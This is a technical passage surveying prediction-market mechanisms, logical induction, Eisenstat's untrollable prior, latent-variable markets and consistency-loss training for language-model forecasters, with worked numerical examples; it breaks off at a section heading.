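Projection changes open bets only when the prices are incoherent. Suppose Duke and Cornell are still at their original prices of 0.50 and 0.30 when Duke loses in the second round. Cornell's 0.30 is still coherent, so if the two team markets are the only ones, projection leaves it unchanged. Conditionalization, however, would raise it to 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

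The Frank-Wolfe market maker recovers part of this rise because it also has a market on the winner of each game. Removing Duke from the fifth-round game's market raises Cornell's price there to 0.60, while the price in Cornell's own market is still 0.30. Projecting those two prices alone gives about 0.445, which is between the updated price and the outdated one.

A market based on a Bayesian network avoids this compromise by keeping one probability distribution over all the questions. The network stores each question's probabilities conditional on a few others, and it treats questions as independent where no path connects them. Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, mention Democratic victories in Ohio and Pennsylvania as a correlation that traders could express. Suppose the market gives the Democrats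 a 0.5 probability of winning Ohio, and a probability of winning Pennsylvania of 0.9 if they win Ohio and 0.3 if they don't. Their overall probability of winning Pennsylvania is then 0.60. A win in Ohio doesn't logically decide Pennsylvania, so projection would leave that probability at 0.60, but the network raises it to 0.90. In *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, by Sun, Laskey and colleagues (2014), the market updates its whole distribution after any question resolves, and then updates each trader's holdings.

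Ordinary trades spread in the same way. Pennock and Xia (2011), in *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, use a formula for the new probability of any event B after someone buys Δ × b contracts on A:

new P(B) = P(B) × [e^Δ P(A given B) + P(not A given B)] / [e^Δ P(A) + P(not A)].

With b = 100, buying 69.3 contracts on Ohio raises its price from 0.50 to 0.667 and Pennsylvania's from 0.60 to 0.70. As the purchase grows without limit, Ohio's price approaches 1 and Pennsylvania's approaches 0.90, so a settled result has the same effect on prices as an infinitely large trade.

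The network makes this calculation manageable when its questions aren't too densely linked. Sun and colleagues report that earlier systems, which listed every combination, could handle only about 20 related yes-or-no questions. But some trades would create dependencies that the network can't represent. Pennock and Xia show that bets involving only directly linked questions never do this in the networks they study, and they suggest approximating the others. If nobody has linked two questions, even indirectly, a result on one can't change the forecast on the other. When questions are linked, the size of the change depends on conditional forecasts, such as the 0.9 for Pennsylvania, which may be wrong.

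### Related bets on today's exchanges

The largest prediction markets no longer work this way. According to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026), major platforms now rely on limit order books, which match buyers with sellers. Coherence between related bets therefore depends largely on traders noticing inconsistencies and finding them worth correcting.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $39.6 million from arbitrage on the exchange Polymarket in the year to April 2025. Almost all of it came from the yes and no sides of one question, or from several exclusive outcomes of one event. Traders made only about $95,000, or 0.24%, from separate markets with a logical link. The researchers used a language model to screen 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election and kept 13 after checking by hand.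 They compared only markets with the same end date, so their figures exclude links between earlier and later questions. They leave cases such as a team winning its semifinal and then the final for future work.

A basketball team that wins by more than a set margin has also won the game, but Polymarket trades the two bets on separate order books. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) reports 290 occasions in 173 professional games in February and March 2026 when the margin bet cost too much relative to the bet on the winner. All but 11 occurred during play, mostly near the end. The median episode lasted 16 seconds and offered a return of about 1%, usually on very few contracts. So traders on a busy exchange keep the prices of bets linked by a simple implication nearly coherent, at least when both bets settle within hours.

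Prices for bets on combinations of events may be less reliable. On the exchange Kalshi, a parlay pays only if all of its events happen. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that parlays across different games cost more than the product of the individual prices, and that the excess grew with the number of games. The individual prices were well calibrated, so they don't explain the excess. Positive correlation between the games could make such prices coherent, but there is little reason to expect much correlation between separate games.

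The time until settlement also matters, because an arbitrageur may have to wait until then to be paid. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) studied Polymarket events with several mutually exclusive outcomes. If "no" contracts are underpriced, a trader can buy them and immediately convert them into cash and "yes" contracts on the other outcomes. Polymarket offers no reverse conversion, so a trader who buys a full set of underpriced "yes" contracts usually has to hold it until the event settles. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, the study found 36 episodes of underpriced "no" contracts and 2,098 of underpriced "yes" sets. This difference is consistent with an effect of the converter but doesn't prove one.

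Waiting would be a much greater obstacle for questions about 2050. A set of contracts that costs 95 cents and is certain to pay $1 in ten years returns only about 0.5% a year, so few traders would tie up money to remove a five-cent inconsistency.

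## Sentences and questions that never settle

Some questions never resolve, whereas a question about an event in 2050 eventually will. Euclid's first four postulates neither prove nor refute his fifth, about parallel lines, so reasoning from those four alone will never settle it. Outside mathematics, people may never agree on whether a country defended itself well in a war. Forecasters can still give such questions probabilities, and links to questions that do resolve can constrain those probabilities.

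### Prices for sentences without proofs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that prices mathematical sentences each day while a theorem prover slowly works through the consequences of some axioms. A share in a sentence works like a prediction-market contract on whether it is true. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unbounded profit from them at bounded risk. Until the theorem prover settles a sentence, a trader's shares in it are valued at what they would be worth in the worlds that the theorems proved so far leave possible.

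Every price converges, even for a sentence that is never proved or refuted. Suppose a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below 0.40 and sell it above 0.60, gaining at least 20 cents each time. These gains would add up without limit, which the definition rules out.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence, the limit also lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price fell towards 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, a third for at most 12.5, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1, but the number of shares would grow without bound. Since the axioms don't refute the sentence, it remains true in some possible world, where every share is worth $1, so the trader's possible profit is unbounded. A trader who sells shares can exploit a price that rises towards 1 in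 the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism.

The argument relies on counting payouts from these shares that the trader never receives. On a real-money exchange, nobody would have this reason to keep buying. Non-dogmatism also applies only to the limit, so someone could set every price to 0 on day 23 and the result would still be a logical inductor.

Simplicity provides a more specific bound. For a sentence that the axioms leave open,

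C × 2^(−κ) ≤ limit price ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ).

Here κ is roughly the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and C is a positive constant shared by all sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call these Occam bounds, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. If C were 0.1, a sentence with κ = 10 would have a limiting probability between about 0.0001 and 0.9999. At κ = 100, the lower bound would be below 10⁻³¹, so the bounds would rule out little besides certainty.

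Within the bounds, the limit for an open sentence depends on how the inductor is built. The algorithm works from a list of all efficient traders and gives the trader in position k, with a budget of b dollars, a weight of 2^(−k−b), so traders near the top of the list get more weight. Reordering the list can change the limit for an open sentence, but every version must converge to 1 on each theorem.

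The limits are coherent, so theorems that link open sentences still constrain their probabilities. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, a logical inductor's limiting probability that the first n are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. The list of axioms is infinite, so giving each an independent probability of 0.5 would instead make the probability that all are true zero.

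### No timetable for convergence

Nobody can calculate in advance how long these prices will take to converge. Suppose someone had a formula that gave, for any sentence and any margin, a deadline after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was provable. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this person could run two searches at once to determine whether any sentence was provable.

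One search is for a proof, and the other is for a margin for which the price is still too low on some day after the matching deadline. The first search succeeds if the sentence is provable. Otherwise, non-dogmatism keeps the limit below 1, so the second succeeds. But no algorithm can decide provability in general, at least for axioms strong enough to describe computer programs, so no computable formula of this kind exists.

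If a sentence has a price of 0.97 after a million days, the price alone isn't enough to determine whether it will go to 1 or stay near 0.97 forever.

### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

A more familiar kind of reasoner keeps one probability distribution over sentences and conditions on each theorem as it arrives. Abram Demski proves in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that a "troll" can drive this reasoner's probability for an open sentence up and down forever by choosing which theorems to prove first, without ever saying anything false.

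The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, assumes that the probabilities are computable, that they obey Boolean logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), and that no theorem starts with probability zero. It works as follows for an open sentence x.

1. The troll finds a theorem t to which the reasoner gives a probability of at most 0.5, given x. One always exists. Otherwise the reasoner would put every theorem above 0.5 and every refutable sentence below it, and no algorithm can separate the two groups.
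2. Since t is a theorem, "x implies t" is one too. The troll proves only this implication to the reasoner.
3. The implication rules out the worlds in which x is true and t is false. These contain at least half of x's probability and none of the probability of "not x", so the odds of x fall by at least half.
4. The troll repeats these steps with new theorems until x is as improbable as desired.
5. To raise x again, the troll finds a refutable sentence c to which the reasoner gives at least 0.5, given "not x", and proves "c implies x". This removes at least half of the probability of "not x", so the odds of x at least double.

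If x starts with a probability of 0.5 and each step halves its odds, its probability falls to 0.333, then 0.2, then 0.111, and is about 0.001 after ten steps. Doubling the odds twenty times then raises it to about 0.999.

Each update is reasonable by itself. Demski compares it to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach-Tarski paradox, in which finitely many pieces of a ball can be reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that result incredible may come to doubt the axiom. The trouble is that the troll proves only the implications that push in one direction.

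Sentences that the axioms decide are also vulnerable, since a troll can make the reasoner very confident of the wrong answer before the reasoner sees the proof. Demski is more concerned that reasoners might mislead themselves by how they choose which proofs to look at next. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* adds that a troll with less computing power could use weaker theorems. If each theorem cut the odds of x by 5%, fourteen would more than halve them.

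A logical inductor avoids endless swings in its probabilities because traders would profit from them, but it doesn't simply condition on each theorem. Demski also reports a suggestion that the reasoner should consider how someone selected the proofs, as a person shown only red balls from a pit should ask who is picking them.

### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior by Sam Eisenstat that follows this idea and still updates by conditioning. The prior starts with a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence some chance of being drawn. The reasoner imagines a random process that draws sentences from μ one at a time and discards any that contradict the earlier ones by Boolean logic. A sentence's probability is the chance that it appears anywhere in this sequence. When a mathematician proves the tenth theorem, the reasoner conditions on that sentence being the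 tenth draw, not only on its being true.

However many implications a troll has proved, an undecided sentence S could still be drawn next, and so could its negation. The probability of S therefore stays between μ(S) and 1 − μ(not S), which limits how far the troll can move it.

The probabilities also converge. For any open sentence S, a large enough finite set of other open sentences contains nearly all those the imagined process might draw before it decides S. A finite set allows only finitely many combinations of answers, so the troll eventually runs out of new links to reveal within it. Later theorems about sentences outside the set barely affect S. By this argument, the limit depends on which sentences the environment eventually asserts, not on their order.

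This protection is weak for most sentences, however. If μ gives S and its negation 0.01 each, a troll may still be able to move the probability of S anywhere between 0.01 and 0.99. Since μ adds up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) objected that, for any chosen margin, the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can still swing to within that margin of both 0 and 1. The swings must eventually die down, but the proof gives no useful limit on how long they last.

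The prior also treats each new theorem as a random draw from μ, no matter how many carefully selected theorems a troll has already presented. And because it requires only Boolean consistency, it can give weight to combinations of sentences that a longer proof would rule out.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) tries to let the prior learn broader patterns, such as that a particular program prints only true sentences. It adds a pool of randomly chosen programs that accept or reject sequences of sentences, and removes those that reject what the reasoner has observed. One unsolved problem is that the method relies on near-certainty that a sentence or its negation will appear within a known time. This conflicts with a belief that neither will appear for an astronomically long time.

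Eisenstat's original prior is similarly mismatched to open questions, because the imagined process eventually decides every sentence. If the axioms leave S open, the limiting probability of S is the chance that random draws would settle it as true. That chance depends on μ, which the designer chooses.

### Options on simpler statements

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that logical induction depends on a chosen set of axioms, doesn't extend easily to claims about the world, and ignores the relation between a general statement and its individual cases. In their market, traders can exchange a contract on a complicated statement for contracts on simpler ones, until they reach a statement that someone can check.

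Some open-ended claims need only a small change to an ordinary contract. "Bob will die" is verifiable, so its contract can pay $1 when he dies. "Bob is immortal" is falsifiable, so its contract can pay $1 immediately, and the holder must return the money if he dies. But neither contract works for a statement with two quantifiers, such as "there is a whole number x that is at least as large as every whole number y". Confirming that a particular x works would take infinitely many checks, and rejecting one x leaves infinitely many others to check.

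Checking only the numbers up to t on day t would give the wrong answer for this statement. It would pass every day, because t is at least as large as every number up to t, but the full statement is false. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that if statements may contain four alternating quantifiers, no computable payout rule can converge to the right answer for every statement.

Their solution is a game between a Verifier, who holds the contract, and a Falsifier, who bets against it. When the statement begins with "there is", the Verifier names a finite set of numbers, and the statement becomes the claim that at least one of them works. When it begins with "for every", the Falsifier names a finite set, and the statement becomes the claim that all of them work. Once no quantifiers remain, anyone can check whether the statement is true, and the winner receives $1.

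For the statement about x and y, the game might go as follows.

1. The Verifier names 12. The statement is now "12 is at least as large as every y".
2. The Falsifier names 13. The statement is now "12 is at least as large as 13".
3. This is false, so the Falsifier wins $1.

Naming several numbers, such as 5 and 12, wouldn't help the Verifier, because the Falsifier can answer with 13. A simple program can always win for the Falsifier by adding one to the largest number named. Traders with this program can profit from any price that stays above 0, so the price converges to 0.

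In general, the price converges to 1 if some program playing the Verifier can beat every program playing the Falsifier, and to 0 if some program playing the Falsifier can beat every program playing the Verifier. But a statement may be true even if no program can find the winning moves. If neither side has a winning program, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove only that the price converges. They also show that these limits can't follow all the usual rules of probability for infinite sets of cases.

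The method can also apply to statistical claims about the world. For example, the claim that a coin's long-run share of heads is one half means that for every margin, there is a number of tosses after which the share always stays within that margin of one half. The Falsifier might name a margin of 0.01, the Verifier might respond with 100,000 tosses, and the Falsifier might then choose a later count of 150,000. Someone can then toss the coin 150,000 times and pay the winner. A finite experiment thus affects who profits from a claim about infinitely many tosses. However, the price also depends on how well people can play, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh warn that it may be distorted if good moves take more computation for one side.

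### Markets on quantities that never resolve

Some claims can't be broken down in this way. We may never observe anything that settles whether Bob committed a crime, but whether he did affects how likely investigators are to find more evidence against him. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave such claims to future work and point to a proposal by the LessWrong writer tailcalled, *Latent variables for prediction markets* (2023). A latent variable is a quantity nobody observes directly. A statistical model connects it to indicators, which are ordinary questions that resolve.

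Suppose a market's forecasts are based on the assumption that the underlying pace of fusion research is either fast or slow. The market has three early indicators, such as whether a regulator will license a plant by next year. It also has the late question L from the earlier fusion example, which is whether fusion will supply a tenth of a country's electricity in 2050. The numbers are again chosen for easy arithmetic.

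| Pace | Probability of this pace | Probability of yes on each early indicator | Probability of yes on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The model treats all four questions as independent once the pace is known. Each early indicator therefore starts at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and L starts at 0.25. If the first two indicators resolve yes, the probability of a fast pace becomes

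(0.3 × 0.8²) / (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2²) = 0.192/0.220, or about 0.873.

The third indicator then rises to 0.72 and L to 0.54.

The market pays traders according to how much they improve its logarithmic score on the indicators' joint outcome, so nobody ever has to rule on whether the pace was fast. For example, a trader might raise the probability of a fast pace from 0.3 to 0.5 before any early indicator resolves. If all three resolve yes, the trader gains ln(0.26/0.1592), or about 0.49. If all three resolve no, the trader loses about 0.33.

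The independence assumption keeps such a market manageable. An unrestricted distribution over ten yes-or-no indicators needs 1,023 separate numbers, while a model with two classes, such as fast and slow, needs only 21. But traders using this model can't express a connection between two indicators that doesn't run through the latent variable.

The outcomes don't determine what the latent variable means. Swapping the labels "fast" and "slow", along with all their probabilities, leaves every forecast and every payment unchanged. In the comments on *Latent variables for prediction markets*, tailcalled agrees that the market would work just as well without a title, and suggests fixing the direction of one indicator to prevent this swap. With several latent variables, traders could also mix them in endless ways without changing any forecast.

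With only two indicators, the outcomes can't determine which one correlates more strongly with the latent variable. In a simple linear model, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their correlations with the latent variable, so a correlation of 0.36 could come from 0.6 and 0.6 or from 0.9 and 0.4. This is why tailcalled recommends at least three indicators, and preferably many more.

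Someone also has to choose the possible values. If a market on a war offers only "Ukraine wins" and "Russia wins", a trader who expects a stalemate must represent it with one of those classes. A continuous scale avoids this problem but needs other assumptions. In tailcalled's demonstration, the latent variable always follows a bell curve, and the probability of each indicator changes along an S-shaped curve.

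One commenter doubted that a simple model could capture a situation as complicated as a war, and expected ordinary conditional markets to work just as well. tailcalled replied that the main benefit is an objective way to score people's judgments about a quantity that has no objective definition. In a later note, tailcalled was less enthusiastic about the idea, mainly because of new doubts about the value of eliciting forecasts at all.

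In the fusion example, the early outcomes can test whether the three indicators tend to agree, as the model predicts. They can't test the conditional forecasts for L in the last column of the table, so the size of L's rise from 0.25 to 0.54 after two early yes answers depends on the model.

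## How a consistency loss moves a forecast that has no outcome

In a market on a latent variable, early outcomes inform the forecast on the late question through an explicit statistical model. Developers of forecasting models can instead use a training loss that scores forecasts on resolved questions and penalizes incoherence between forecasts on linked questions. The training algorithm then adjusts all the forecasts together. This is a form of semi-supervised training, which combines examples that have known answers with examples that don't.

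### The three terms of the loss

Yuan and colleagues train one language model to revise another model's forecasts. It receives a cluster of linked questions, along with the other model's probabilities and reasoning, and gives a new probability for each question. Only one question in each cluster has a recorded outcome. The loss is a weighted sum of three averages:

loss = w₁ × average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)² over the resolved questions
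+ w₂ × average penalty over the links
+ w₃ × average of (pᵢ − uᵢ)² over all the questions.

Here pᵢ is the new forecast, yᵢ the outcome and uᵢ the starting forecast. The first line is the Brier score, the second is the consistency loss, and the last is the proximity term, which discourages large changes. The penalty depends on the type of link.

| Link | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: exactly one of two events happens | (sum of the two forecasts − 1)² | 0.6 and 0.5 cost 0.01 |
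| Partition: exactly one of several events happens | (sum of all the forecasts − 1)² | 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 cost 0.09 |
| Nested events: the narrower implies the broader | narrower forecast − broader forecast, or 0 if that is negative | 0.5 for the narrower and 0.4 for the broader cost 0.1 |

For a longer chain of nested events, the penalty is the average of the penalties for neighboring pairs. Yuan and colleagues give the three terms almost equal weights and multiply the penalty for nested events by five.

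The averaging also gives the outcome more weight than any one starting forecast. The test clusters contain about seven questions each, so each starting forecast makes up about a seventh of the proximity average, while the one outcome makes up the whole Brier average. When the resolved question's forecast is equally far from the outcome and from its starting value, the outcome therefore pulls on it about seven times as hard.

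This loss fits a general recipe in *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which adds a weighted consistency term to an ordinary accuracy term. The accuracy term is there to prevent trivial solutions, such as answering 0.5 to every question and its negation. When Dragonevskiy penalized incoherence without a Brier score on the linked statements, half the training runs collapsed. They produced either forecasts that were all 0.5 or extreme forecasts that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth.

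### The pull on an unresolved forecast

Suppose A and B are opposites, with forecasts a and b. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each forecast as a number that can move on its own, and give every squared term a weight of 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to b is

2(a + b − 1) + 2(b − starting value of b).

Training lowers b when this is positive and raises b when it is negative. Its first part comes from the link and its second from the proximity term. Neither part contains an outcome, so the answer to A can affect b only by first changing a.

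Suppose A starts at 0.6, B starts at 0.5, and A resolves yes. The gradient on b is then 0.2, the same as if A were still open. If training moves each forecast by a tenth of its gradient, the first step takes B to 0.48 in both cases. The same step takes A to 0.66 if it has resolved yes, or to 0.58 if it is still open. The second step then takes B to 0.456 if A has resolved yes, or to 0.472 if A is still open.

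A real language model's forecasts share parameters, so scoring A can change B directly, even when the loss doesn't link them. How strongly a forecast responds also depends on how the model expresses probabilities. Yuan and colleagues calculate each forecast p from the relative probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no", so p is an S-shaped function of the model's log-odds. The gradient on the log-odds is the gradient on the forecast multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.02 when p is 0.02, so the same violation has a weaker effect on a confident forecast.

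### Two opposite questions, solved exactly

If training continues until nothing changes, it reaches the minimum of

(a − 1)² + (a + b − 1)² + (a − 0.6)² + (b − 0.5)².

Setting both gradients to zero gives 3a + b = 2.6 and a + 2b = 1.5, so a = 0.74 and b = 0.38.

Only part of B's total fall of 0.12 comes from the outcome. The starting forecasts added up to 1.1, so the consistency penalty would have lowered both of them anyway. Without the outcome term (a − 1)², the minimum is at about 0.567 for A and 0.467 for B. The penalty alone therefore lowers B by about 0.033, and adding the outcome lowers it by another 0.087, or 72% of the total.

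If A had resolved no, the minimum would have been at 0.34 for A and 0.58 for B. A's outcome therefore changes the forecast for B by 0.20. Logically it should change it by 1, because B is the opposite of A and has in fact resolved no. The change is smaller because A's own forecast moves by only 0.4 rather than 1, limited by its starting value and its link to B. B's forecast then moves half as far as A's, limited by its own starting value, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

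The final forecasts add up to 1.12, which is slightly less coherent than before, because the outcome raised A faster than the link lowered B.

The table shows that the outcome has a larger effect on the unresolved forecast under other weights. "Exact coherence" means that the forecasts must add up to 1. Pres and colleagues list this requirement as an alternative to a penalty.

| Change to the unit weights | A | B | B without the outcome | Part of B's fall due to the outcome |
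|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.740 | 0.380 | 0.467 | 0.087 |
| Consistency weight of 10 | 0.706 | 0.313 | 0.452 | 0.140 |
| Exact coherence | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.150 |
| Proximity weight of 0.1 | 0.928 | 0.111 | 0.452 | 0.342 |

The proximity term is the main limit on how far the forecasts move here. Even enforcing coherence exactly passes on less than half as much movement as weakening the proximity term does. Without a proximity term, A would go to 1 and B to 0.

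That would be right for these two questions, but the model also has to forecast new ones, and those forecasts should match how often such questions resolve yes. The model learns these frequencies from many clusters, so the two-question minimum shows how one example pushes the forecast, not what the model will forecast after training.

### Other penalties for the same link

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, show that the squared penalty for a negation equals twice the squared distance from the forecasts to the nearest coherent pair. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, that pair is 0.55 and 0.45, so the squared distance is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 and the penalty is 0.01. The penalty's gradient shrinks as the forecasts approach coherence, so training stops short of it.

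Andrews proposes penalizing a model by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, the measure used in the stock example. For a question and its negation, this is half the absolute value of a + b − 1, so its pull is equally strong for large and small violations. Replacing the squared penalty with this one in the two-question problem, with a weight of 1, moves A to exactly 0.70 and B to 0.30.

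Both penalties are zero for every coherent forecast. An older one isn't. The loss in Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that independent random answers, drawn using the model's probabilities, would satisfy the rule. If exactly one of A and B must be true, it is

−ln[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

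This is 0.69 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5, about 0.49 for 0.74 and 0.26, and zero only for 1 and 0 in either order. It therefore rewards confidence as well as coherence. That suits images of handwritten digits, since each image has one label. With only 100 labeled images, adding this term raised the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' network from 78.5% to 98.4%. But a forecaster whose honest probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26 could lower the loss by exaggerating them.

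### Nested events and partitions

The penalty for nested events has no gradient once the forecasts are in the right order. In the fusion example, the forecast is 0.3 for S, a plant before 2030, and 0.5 for T, a plant by the end of 2050. S implies T, so this order is correct and the penalty is zero.

If S resolves yes, the Brier and proximity terms alone would raise its forecast to 0.65. The penalty becomes active once S's forecast passes T's starting forecast of 0.5, and it pushes T up. With unit weights, both forecasts settle at 0.60. If T had started at 0.9, S would have stayed below it and T wouldn't have moved.

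If S resolves no, its forecast falls to 0.15. This is still below the forecast for T, so T stays at 0.5. Conditionalization would have lowered T to about 0.286. The penalty can't make this update because it contains no information about how much of T's probability depended on an early plant.

In a partition, a no on one outcome does raise the forecasts on the others, but not in the proportions that conditionalization would give. In the earlier partition of dates for the first plant, the forecasts were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and conditioning on a no for the earliest date raised the other two to 0.286 and 0.714. Suppose instead that training brings the earliest date's forecast to 0 and makes the three forecasts sum to exactly 1. The proximity term then minimizes the total squared change by adding 0.15 to each of the other two, giving 0.35 and 0.65. Both pairs are coherent, but the squared distance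 is unrelated to the forecaster's earlier beliefs about timing.

### Two-way and one-way flow

A symmetric penalty also pulls the scored answer towards the unscored one. Without the link, A would have settled at 0.80, halfway between its starting value and its outcome. With the link, it settled at 0.74, because B's starting value of 0.5 implied 0.5 for A too. This raised A's Brier score from 0.04 to about 0.068.

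The pull can also improve the scored forecast when the unresolved forecast is good enough. If B had started at 0.1, implying 0.9 for A, A would have settled at 0.82.

Developers who want A to influence B, but not the reverse, can block the gradient on A's side of the link. The training algorithm then treats A's forecast as fixed when it calculates the consistency penalty, and changes only B's forecast to reduce that penalty. A settles at 0.80 and B at 0.35. B would have settled at 0.45 without the outcome, so the outcome now accounts for 0.10 of B's fall, up from 0.087 without the block. If someone blocks B's side by mistake, A goes to 0.70 and B stays at 0.5.

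Image classifiers are often trained with this technique. The model should give the same label to a picture and a distorted copy, and many methods adjust only the prediction for the copy. Gong, Wang and Liu (*AlphaMatch*, 2020) suggest that this works better than adjusting both predictions because the consistency term interferes less with learning from labeled pictures. They also point out that such updates don't, in general, minimize any fixed loss.

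In the two-question case, changing A alters the pull on B, but changing B no longer alters the pull on A. These two effects would be equal if the updates followed the gradient of a single smooth function. The updates still settle here because A reaches its final value regardless of B. In larger systems they may not, and Gong and colleagues saw one such method get much worse during long training with few labels. In a neural network, any update made for B can also still change the forecast for A, because the two forecasts share parameters.

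### What the nearest coherent forecasts guarantee

Pushing forecasts towards coherence might seem risky when nobody knows which of them is wrong. But incoherent forecasts always have a coherent alternative with a better total score, and the proof by Predd and colleagues identifies one and gives a minimum for the saving. Let q be the original forecasts, π the nearest coherent ones, and w the eventual answers written as zeros and ones. For the Brier score, their inequality says

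(distance from π to w)² ≤ (distance from q to w)² − (distance from q to π)².

The sum of the Brier scores is the squared distance from the forecasts to the answers. Moving the forecasts to π therefore lowers this sum by at least the squared distance moved, whatever the answers turn out to be.

The proof uses only one property of the coherent set, which is that it contains every weighted average of its members. A small step from π towards w therefore stays in the set. If the lines from π to q and from π to w met at less than a right angle, such a step would reach a point closer to q than π is. But π is the nearest point in the set to q, so the angle must be at least a right angle. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem, and a larger angle only increases the saving.

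Yuan and colleagues discuss a forecaster who gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.45 for both. The squared distance between the original and coherent forecasts is again 0.005. The table shows how the Brier scores change in each possible world.

| Result | "At least 1%" | "At least 5%" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
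| Wins by 5% or more | −0.0575 | +0.0525 | −0.0050 |
| Wins by 1% to 5% | −0.0575 | −0.0475 | −0.1050 |
| Anything else | +0.0425 | −0.0475 | −0.0050 |

The total always falls by at least 0.005, but in two of the three worlds one of the forecasts gets worse. Yuan and colleagues object that if the true probabilities were 0.40 and 0.30, the move would make a correct forecast worse. They are right, and the expected score on the first question would rise by 0.0025. But the expected score on the second would fall by 0.0175, so the guarantee also holds. The objection matters more when only one of the two questions counts, as in their main accuracy measure, which covers only the original questions. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't mean that the forecast for a particular question about 2050 will improve.

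Dragonevskiy shows that the result still holds when the correction enforces only some of the links, so correcting small groups of forecasts can't raise the total error. Predd and colleagues extend the result to allow a different scoring rule for each event. A forecaster with more confidence in the 0.40 forecast could give its squared error four times the weight, which would move both forecasts to 0.42. The guarantee would then apply to the weighted total error.

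Links through conditional forecasts differ because they involve products of probabilities. Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, show that moving a forecast to the nearest point on a curved set can increase its error. They prove that the move reduces the error whatever the outcome if the set curves like a bowl and the original forecast lies outside the bowl. But the set for a product of two probabilities is shaped like a saddle, and there their guarantee covers only outcomes close enough to the corrected forecast. Yes-or-no outcomes are usually far from that forecast.

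A forecaster who gives 0.5 to S, to L given S, and to "S and L" is incoherent, because the last number should be the product of the other two. The nearest coherent forecasts are about 0.59, 0.59 and 0.348. If both S and L happen, moving to these forecasts worsens the total Brier score from 0.75 to about 0.762.

### When a link is false

All these calculations assume that the links are correct. Suppose A and B are two wordings of the same question, but someone recorded them as opposites. A resolves yes, so B should rise. The loss still moves A to 0.74 and B to 0.38, and B's Brier score worsens from 0.25 to about 0.384. With the correct penalty, (a − b)², B would have moved to 0.62 and scored about 0.144.

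The minimum training loss is 0.116 with either the false link or the true one, so the mistake can't be detected from the loss. It could be found only from an outcome for B or by checking the link itself.

Pres and colleagues' rule requires contradictory answers to two statements that contradict each other. This works when one of the statements is known to be true, but two contradictory statements can both be false. For example, forecasts that give two companies a 0.2 chance each of building the first fusion plant are coherent, since a third company might build it or nobody might. A negation penalty on these forecasts would be 0.36 and would push both towards 0.5.

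A false link also removes the projection guarantee, because the real outcome may lie outside the supposed coherent set. Moving the forecasts for A and B from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers their total Brier score by 0.005 if A and B are opposites, but raises it by 0.095 if both resolve yes. If both resolved yes one time in twenty and the link held otherwise, the average improvement would be zero.

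Yuan and colleagues used a language model to check their generated links. It rejected one of 1,581 negations, 25 of 1,587 nested chains and 35 of 404 partitions. They then reviewed 50 approved groups of each type by hand and found no errors, which puts the error rate for each type below 5.82% with 95% confidence.

Dragonevskiy tested whether a training system could learn to avoid false relations. A small trading network chose among bets against a model's forecasts, and half of the bets relied on relations that didn't hold. The experiment calculated each guaranteed profit over every combination of answers that was actually possible, so bets on false relations earned nothing. The network learned to place about 75% of its budget on bets that relied on true ones. This works only where someone already knows which combinations are possible.

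A smaller consistency weight limits the damage from false links but also weakens true ones. With a weight of 0.1 in the two-question problem, a false link lowers B only to 0.474. If the link is true, only 0.018 of B's movement comes from the outcome.

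## How influence weakens along chains and networks of questions

A question about 2050 may be linked to questions that resolve soon only through a chain of intermediate questions. When training balances a consistency loss against a proximity term, each link in the chain passes on only part of the change in forecast that reaches it.

### A chain of equal questions

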